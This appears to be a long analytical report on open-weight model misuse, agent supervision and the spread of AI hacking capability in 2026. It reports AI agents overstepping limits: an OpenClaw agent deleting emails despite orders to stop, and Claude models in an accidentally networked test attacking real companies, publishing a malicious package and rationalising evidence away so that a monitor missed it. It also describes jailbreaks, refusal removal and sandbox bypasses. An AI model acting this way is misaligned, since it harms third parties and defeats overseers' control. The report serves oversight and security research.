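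The number of downloadable models is a poor measure of the danger. Many are copies of one another in different file formats or sizes. A thousand more copies of a weak model add almost nothing to what people can do, while a single good copy of a much more capable model could add a great deal.

### Licences as promises

Most open-weight models come with a licence, and some licences forbid harmful uses. Meta's terms for its Llama models, for example, rule out violence, weapons development and military work. Other developers use standard open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which don't restrict how the model is used, so users of those models haven't agreed to avoid harmful uses.

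A licence has no effect on how the model runs. If someone breaks the terms, the developer can withdraw permission or sue, but it first has to find out who they are and what they did. It usually learns of a violation only if the user publishes something or a journalist or court uncovers it. Even after a Meta model was allegedly used for Chinese military purposes in breach of its licence, the downloaded copies would have kept working.

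The terms can also get lost as people alter and share a model. Some developers make users log in before downloading, but Sokhansanj points out that people who upload their own versions don't necessarily require this. Someone who gets a model third-hand may never have seen or agreed to the original licence.

About half of the modified models he found (4,386 of 8,608) came from Llama, so Meta's restrictions should in principle have applied to them. But the origin of some altered models is hidden or hard to work out, and people also merge several models into one. A developer can hardly enforce its terms on a model it doesn't recognise. Casper and colleagues also note that open-weight models often pass through many hands in different countries, which makes it difficult to decide who is accountable.

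Licences probably influence businesses more than individuals, because businesses have lawyers, as well as reputations and money to lose. An individual planning a serious crime already risks prison, so liability for breach of contract is unlikely to deter them.

### How Hugging Face applies its rules

A hosting site has more practical power than a licence because it can delete the public copy. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy doesn't clearly forbid models that never refuse a request, so the site has to judge what each model is for, often from little more than the uploader's description.

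In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model. The altered version's name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader, labelled "unrestricted" or "abliterated", stayed on the site. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which the uploader said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, but this only added another promise and did not really restrict access.

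Other uploaders also advertised their models for attacks, but those models remained on the site. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others. If it does rely mainly on labels, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a less explicit name. The model would be just as capable, although fewer people looking for a hacking tool might find it.

The rules on sexual images are clearer, but Hugging Face has enforced them unevenly. Its policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. After journalists found hundreds of tools for making fake pornography of female celebrities, the company took some down. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that many similar tools remained and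 that most of the uploaders still appeared to have accounts.

In July 2026, a European watchdog reported that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). So a user who wants such images often doesn't have to find an altered tool or disguise the request.

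Deleted models also reappear on other sites, which makes a ban by one site less effective. Under pressure from payment companies, another sharing site banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

But moderation might help a good deal in the short term, because a few uploaders account for most of the downloads. In Sokhansanj's data, 1,303 accounts shared modified models, but the top five received 60.6% of recorded downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. One account, apparently run by a single person, received more than a fifth of the downloads. If Hugging Face removed these accounts, casual users would have more trouble finding a well-made model.

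Because of this concentration, a few people's decisions also have a large effect. If the five busiest uploaders stopped, downloads might fall sharply for a while. But the unilateralist's curse applies again, since any of the other accounts could then fill the gap with files that thousands of people already have.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. The evidence from Grok supports him, because image-making fell sharply after users had to pay even a small subscription fee. Having to alter a model themselves would presumably deter far more people than the fee did, though fewer as the process gets easier.

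### Who wants a model that never refuses

Most of the evidence of harmful use consists of individual cases. NPR describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for software that removes a model's refusals. Neither case shows that the model gave useful help or that anyone carried out the plan.

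The evidence is much stronger for sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. The images themselves are the harm, so an offender doesn't need a laboratory, accomplices or any further skill. Casper and colleagues also mention research that found open-weight models trained specifically for malicious tasks. Criminals can sell access to such models, so their customers don't have to alter or run a model themselves.

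Many criminals still use hosted models, despite the risk of a ban. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of malicious hackers are one example, and the trade in stolen access keys is another. People wouldn't do this if a free download served them equally well, so models stripped of safeguards have probably been less capable or less convenient. An offender can also use both kinds together. Sokhansanj cites a team that showed how someone could develop ransomware with an uncensored model, then improve it with a stronger one that still had its safeguards.

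Terrorists may have a particular reason to prefer private models. Tech Against Terrorism accepts that they favour simple, familiar tools, but points out that a model with its safeguards removed is cheap and easy to use on a private computer, where no provider can monitor it. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to use such models for research and planning, but it doesn't mean the models will let them carry out attacks they can't carry out now.

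A model without refusals might also affect what a person wants to do. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some altered models respond with cheerful praise to a user's idea of building a bomb. He worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. Nobody appears to have measured that effect, but a refusal can interrupt a person who is still making up their mind.

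Many people have lawful reasons to want fewer refusals. Security researchers need to study malicious software and test whether attacks work, and NPR's interviewees said police could use altered models to simulate terrorist plots. Harabor and colleagues mention that AI safety researchers also use altered models. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while fighting off an attacker, after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

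That incident is a good argument for open-weight models and against excessive refusals, but a weaker one for stripped models, because nothing suggests that Hugging Face had altered GLM-5.2. Privacy is also a better argument for open-weight models than for stripped ones. A patient or lawyer may have good reason to keep conversations on their own computer, and an unaltered model allows that just as well as a stripped one.

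Fiction is a more direct reason to remove refusals. A crime novelist may need a convincing murderer, and the user in Grosse and Ebert's survey who wanted a gory scene had already been refused. "Roleplay" was a common enough label that Sokhansanj used it as a search word, though this doesn't show how many people use the models for stories. Several people on X have said they use stripped models for pornography, which may or may not involve real people.

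Other users object to refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing them, calls the safeguards "censorship". He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that letting only the powerful use unrestricted models would entrench their power. The objection has some force when refusals block lawful speech or reflect a government's political rules, but much less when they block instructions for mass murder. Most programs that remove refusals don't distinguish between these cases.

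Companies could reduce demand for models without safeguards by refusing fewer harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as on refusing harmful ones. A developer whose model refuses everything remotely sensitive may look safe while driving its more frustrated users to models that refuse nothing.

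Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that most demand for stripped models comes from legitimate research, and Woodward agreed that they can be effective tools for defenders. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits didn't justify the risks, especially because nobody can control a model after its release. Arditi, whose research helped make the alterations possible, said he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing every safeguard.

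Lawful users are also at risk, because they have to trust whoever altered the model. Harabor and colleagues ask how anyone would know if the uploader had added a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Most models with their safeguards removed come from individuals, and all of them differ from the original. A security researcher who gives one access to sensitive files is relying on a stranger not to have added a backdoor.

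### Why downloads don't count harmful users

The modified models in Sokhansanj's study together had about 43.1 million recorded downloads. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time, so the total doesn't necessarily mean that a large number of people wanted an AI without limits.

Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and the total number of downloads can be far higher than the number of users. A person who sets up a new computer may download the same model again, and a business that rents temporary servers may do so every time it starts one. The total can also leave out people, because users can get the files from one another or elsewhere, and because Hugging Face gave no download figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories.

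Even if we knew exactly how many users there were, we wouldn't know how many were dangerous. In the earlier formula, the count would help us estimate N, the number of people with access, but not w, the share willing to cause harm. That share may well be higher than among users of hosted chatbots, because someone planning a crime has more reason than most to seek out a private model that never refuses.

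Suppose 100 million people use hosted chatbots and 100 of them, or one in a million, want to cause serious harm. A million people then switch to stripped models, including all 100 who want to cause harm. Among users of stripped models, one in 10,000 would be dangerous, a hundred times the original rate. The other 99.99% would be harmless, so Weidmann could be right that nearly everyone who wants these models has an innocent purpose, even if the models attract every user the companies most want to stop.

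## AI agents: when the user is the supervisor

Carelessness is a particular risk with AI agents, because they act with their users' accounts and files, often faster than the users can follow.

### How an agent acts

An agent combines a language model with a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The user sets a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model proposes a step, such as editing a file or running a command. The harness checks the step against its permission settings, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to decide. If the step is approved, the harness carries it out and reports the result to the model, which proposes the next step. A session can include hundreds of steps, and the agent usually has the same access to the computer as its user.

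The user first decides what the agent can reach. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts by people using OpenClaw, a free agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. One user was getting the agent a phone number and "access to a debit card with access to capital". People who wrote about risk mostly described the access they had granted, usually during installation, rather than harm they had suffered. They therefore made one of the most important safety decisions before seeing how the agent behaved.

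The user also chooses how many steps to approve. Of the six coding agents Zhong and colleagues compared, three asked by default before changing a file in the user's project.

Isolating the agent in a sandbox is another choice, but only two of the six products turned one on by default. If a command failed inside the sandbox, both could offer to rerun it outside, so a user in a hurry could bypass the protection with a click.

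Finally, the user has to notice when something is going wrong and stop the agent. The agent may give no warning. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was clear, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Where the outcome was clear, 40% of the harm was permanent. People are more likely to report disasters than successes, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage.

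### Why attention fades

Suppose a programmer's agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 2,000 would cause serious damage. A dangerous request appears about once every ten working days. If reading a request properly takes ten seconds, the programmer spends 33 minutes a day on it, or about five and a half hours for each dangerous request. Clicking "allow" without reading takes a second and is the right answer 1,999 times out of 2,000. These numbers are illustrative, but a sensible person in this position might stop reading the requests.

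*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that, long before agents existed, few people read or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. Requests from agents are harder to judge because they may not contain the necessary information. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a program. If the project includes malicious code from elsewhere, the same command can secretly read the user's login keys, and a user who read the whole request would still approve it.

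Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who gets tired, not a study of real people. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, one of them dangerous, and a reviewer who must approve all 100 has a 10% chance of catching the dangerous one. Software could instead show the reviewer only the ten steps that look riskiest. If those ten include the dangerous step 80% of the time, and a less tired reviewer catches it in 60% of those cases, the overall chance of catching it rises to 48%. This works only if the software is good at picking out risky steps.

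### How closely people supervise

The largest study of how people supervise agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Trust probably explains part of this increase. But Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who are comfortable giving an agent freedom may also be more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions.

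Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly all requests were harmless. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous.

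An outside company ran a study for Anthropic in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier requests.

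The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at stake. That may explain why so few caught the command, but it explains the decline less well, because the stakes were low throughout. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

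Independent research also finds that attention fades. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards.

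People may well overestimate their own care, and this can't be checked from the survey. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. That is a reasonable way to save effort, as long as users can recognize dangerous requests by how they look.

People outside the software industry also often let AI agents exceed their instructions, even with few requests to review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant for a day. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those an AI model passed to them. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading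 private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| How participants supervised | Average requests to approve | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided cases passed on by an AI model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did so little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant had just approved them.

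Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Of the people who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many would consider helpful. But 35% also let it read private messages it didn't need for the task. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group that set rules. Participants considered at most 18 requests, so tiredness can hardly be the whole explanation. People also seem to approve actions because an assistant has suggested them.

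### OpenClaw in early 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware. The agent began deleting her emails anyway and continued after she twice told it to stop. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she "had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

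Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and came to trust it because it performed well there, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But her request for confirmation was only an instruction in the conversation. When a conversation gets too long for the model to handle, the software condenses the earlier parts, and Yue said this removed her instruction, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A permission setting enforced by the harness wouldn't have depended on what remained in the conversation.

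She called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*. But if someone who works on AI safety can mistake an instruction for a control, most other users presumably can too. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 38 involved a model ignoring an instruction, and 28 involved an instruction that had dropped out of the text the model was working from.

Other OpenClaw users exposed their computers to strangers. The program's control point should be reachable only from the user's own machine, but checks in late March 2026 found around 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, according to *ASTELD* (2026). Attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them by known methods. Some users had opened the connection deliberately, while others had misconfigured the software. Ma and colleagues quote a Reddit user who blamed the default settings,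 saying they left the connection open unless the user closed it.

Users could also install harmful add-ons by mistake. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 over six days in January and February that posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading systems. Their convincing instructions led people to install the malware themselves. Criminals wrote the add-ons, but the attack relied on users trusting a stranger's software with whatever the agent could access.

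Some users did limit their agents from the start. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't reach personal files. Ma and colleagues found that people often described agents still doing useful work within such limits. Constant permission requests were less popular. One user asked how to stop the agent from requesting permission "to do things I am asking it to do", and assumed the interruptions meant the setup was faulty.

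### When Claude's test environment was connected to the internet

Professionals can also wrongly assume that an AI agent is isolated. Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack, using exercises that require it to find a secret on a target computer in a fictional scenario. An outside partner built some of these exercises. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, as Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

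In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database.

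In each run, the models worked for about 10 to 34 hours without human instructions. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products. The testers therefore relied heavily on the isolation, and nobody stepped in when it failed. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search of the records missed it, and the company found it only in August.

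Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it doesn't blame only the configuration. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing signs that the internet was real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. In reruns, it usually kept attacking when the researchers gave it stronger evidence that it wasn't, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

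Watching more closely might have helped, depending on what the supervisor watched. Anthropic later tested several automated monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The check now used in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Another monitor, which read the models' written reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A human supervisor who relied on the model's explanations could have made the same mistake.

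Open internet access can also be deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute intentionally connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Approving every step may be the wrong standard for good supervision. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise, but have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It warns regulators that requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer.

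The evidence on approval fatigue supports the second part of this argument. People also pay more attention when a decision is worth their time. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A person can judge a plan by whether it is what they wanted, without working out what a line of code does. But people often reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans.

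The evidence that interrupting keeps people safe is weaker. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder concluded that they "don't intervene much more often" than beginners. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons have more to do with getting the work done than with safety. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The study didn't measure whether users stepped in before or after a harmful action.

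In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and many probably do both, depending on the task. Users can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it, and agents are most useful when nobody has to watch them.

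When requests reached Anthropic's models through other companies' software, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not ask at the right moments.

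Interrupting is also easier in programming, where people can test the result and often restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that in fields such as law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's work can take considerable effort. Stopping the agent may be too late if it has already sent an email or leaked a password. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, few enough that a person could reasonably approve each one beforehand. But these actions can be hard to identify, since a build command that looks harmless can also leak a password.

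## How fast capability spreads: the hacking models of 2026

Anyone who wants to use AI without a company watching has to run an open-weight model. The best open-weight models have consistently been worse at hacking than the best closed ones. A few companies decide who may use a dangerous capability while only closed models have it. Once an open-weight model has it too, safety depends on the restraint of everyone who can download and run that model.

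The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. Hacking is the best-documented case. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected organisations. By about the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model with similar skills.

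### How evaluators measure the lag

Evaluators measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests, finding the closed model that an open one roughly equals, and counting the months between their releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 for two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as attacking a website or solving a cryptography problem. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, while the hardest usually take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The second is a simulated computer network that the model must break into and cross without help. One of these networks takes 32 steps across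 about 20 machines to complete, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it.

AISI concluded that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

Two other groups have made similar estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government, combined the results of several hacking tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index kept by the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3, the next model in Z.ai's series.

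| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated networks | None named; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
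| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

These results don't clearly show that the lag is still shrinking. DeepSeek's model did worse on the simulated networks than AISI's headline range suggests, and Barry's later estimate would fit within the 2025 range. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so a patient attacker might do somewhat better with them. However, nobody was defending the networks, which probably made them easier to attack.

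The lag also doesn't measure how many people can run the model once it is available. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so even at one byte each it needs about 320 gigabytes, around ten times the memory of the best gaming graphics cards. But people can rent bigger machines, and open models are cheap to use. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, although each attempt would probably get less far.

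### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. The strategy would track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and strengthen safeguards. She agrees that AI could make terrible attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly once a developer has first reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

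Toner compares this to a world in which engineers keep finding ways to build a nuclear bomb with less uranium. At first, governments could watch the large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

She proposes instead to treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, governments could help the companies that run essential services improve their security, encourage new defensive tools built with the best closed models, and plan how to recover from large attacks. For biology, they could screen orders for genetic material, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses.

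The buffer can be longer than the diffusion lag because it starts when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it. People can lengthen it in two ways, by forecasting capabilities earlier and by delaying open releases. Toner supports earlier forecasting and modest delays, as long as nobody expects a delay to last forever.

She also warns that the buffer may be too short. Essential services could prove very hard to secure, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. In the second case there might be no buffer at all, regardless of the lag evaluators had measured.

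The buffer delays the point at which safety depends on a very large number of users. Until then, it depends on the restraint of a few developers. The unilateralist's curse applies to them too, because even if several refuse to publish a dangerous model, the buffer ends when another publishes one.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2

To attack software, an attacker needs to find a flaw and have an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Until early 2026, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

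Claude Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits than earlier models. ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Anthropic reports that for 21 of the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview built the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code they like. Only one other model had done this, for two flaws and with the help of specially built software. Epoch AI also found a large jump in exploit ability on its index.

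Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Instead, it gave trusted defenders access through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they would have a head start before attackers had similar models. This is very close to what Toner recommends. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw protects users only once someone has written a fix and they have installed it. Until they install it, a published fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures how well a model can use this information.

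Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The day before GLM-5.2's release, the US government had restricted two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5.2 was far less capable than those two models or Mythos Preview, but there were no restrictions on who could have it.

Its safeguards worked best against people who were open about their intentions. CAISI sent it 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added public jailbreaks. But when the testers asked it to build exploits without saying they were for an attack, it refused none of the ten tasks.

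Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that within about a week, criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Some found they could do it just by claiming a defensive purpose. Yet Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs in circulation weren't very good. He said the skill needed to use AI for attacks on a much larger scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

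Baker was giving an expert's impression, not a measurement. If he was right, many criminals wanted to carry out more attacks than they could manage, so the number of attacks was low partly because hacking is hard, and the criminals' restraint had little to do with it.

Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a private model would help such people more than a stronger one that a company could monitor. In his view, no single task holds most criminal groups back, so they would gain most from an agent that could help at every stage of an attack. One person could manage a team of these agents and check on them only occasionally. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a little help at each of five steps greatly increased the chance of completing them all.

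In the same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them.

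### Z.ai's two-week delay

In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its protections. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

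Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai had commercial as well as public-spirited reasons for the release, because its business depends on people using its models.

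The protections were systems that screened risky requests, systems that monitored the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model after release, then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

About 20 weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Z.ai's delay accounted for two of them. Two weeks may be long enough to fix a serious flaw that someone has already reported, but it is far too short for the large training and rebuilding programmes that Toner has in mind.

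A short delay can also give governments time to test a model. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a joint evaluation carried out before the planned open release. Such a test can warn defenders about a model's capabilities, but it can limit the release only if the developer is willing to change its plans.

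### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored nearly as high as Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the first four models in the table, and the journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's results for the other two. The score is the share of possible steps towards a powerful exploit that a model completed across all the flaws, so a model can score 54% without building complete exploits for 54% of them.

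| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as a download | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | The public, through a company | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, through a company | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, as a download | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos 5 | Selected organisations | 78.0% | Z.ai |

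The two testers may have set up their tests differently, so the small difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is too large to dismiss as a difference in test setup. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits.

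Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article about Anthropic's warning over the model, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were about 12% and 14%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

By this measure, the lag for building exploits was a little under five months, shorter than Barry's six to seven months for hacking in general. Closed models had also improved by then. In a timed test by Z.ai, Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-building tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 completed 130. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 therefore still had the better tool.

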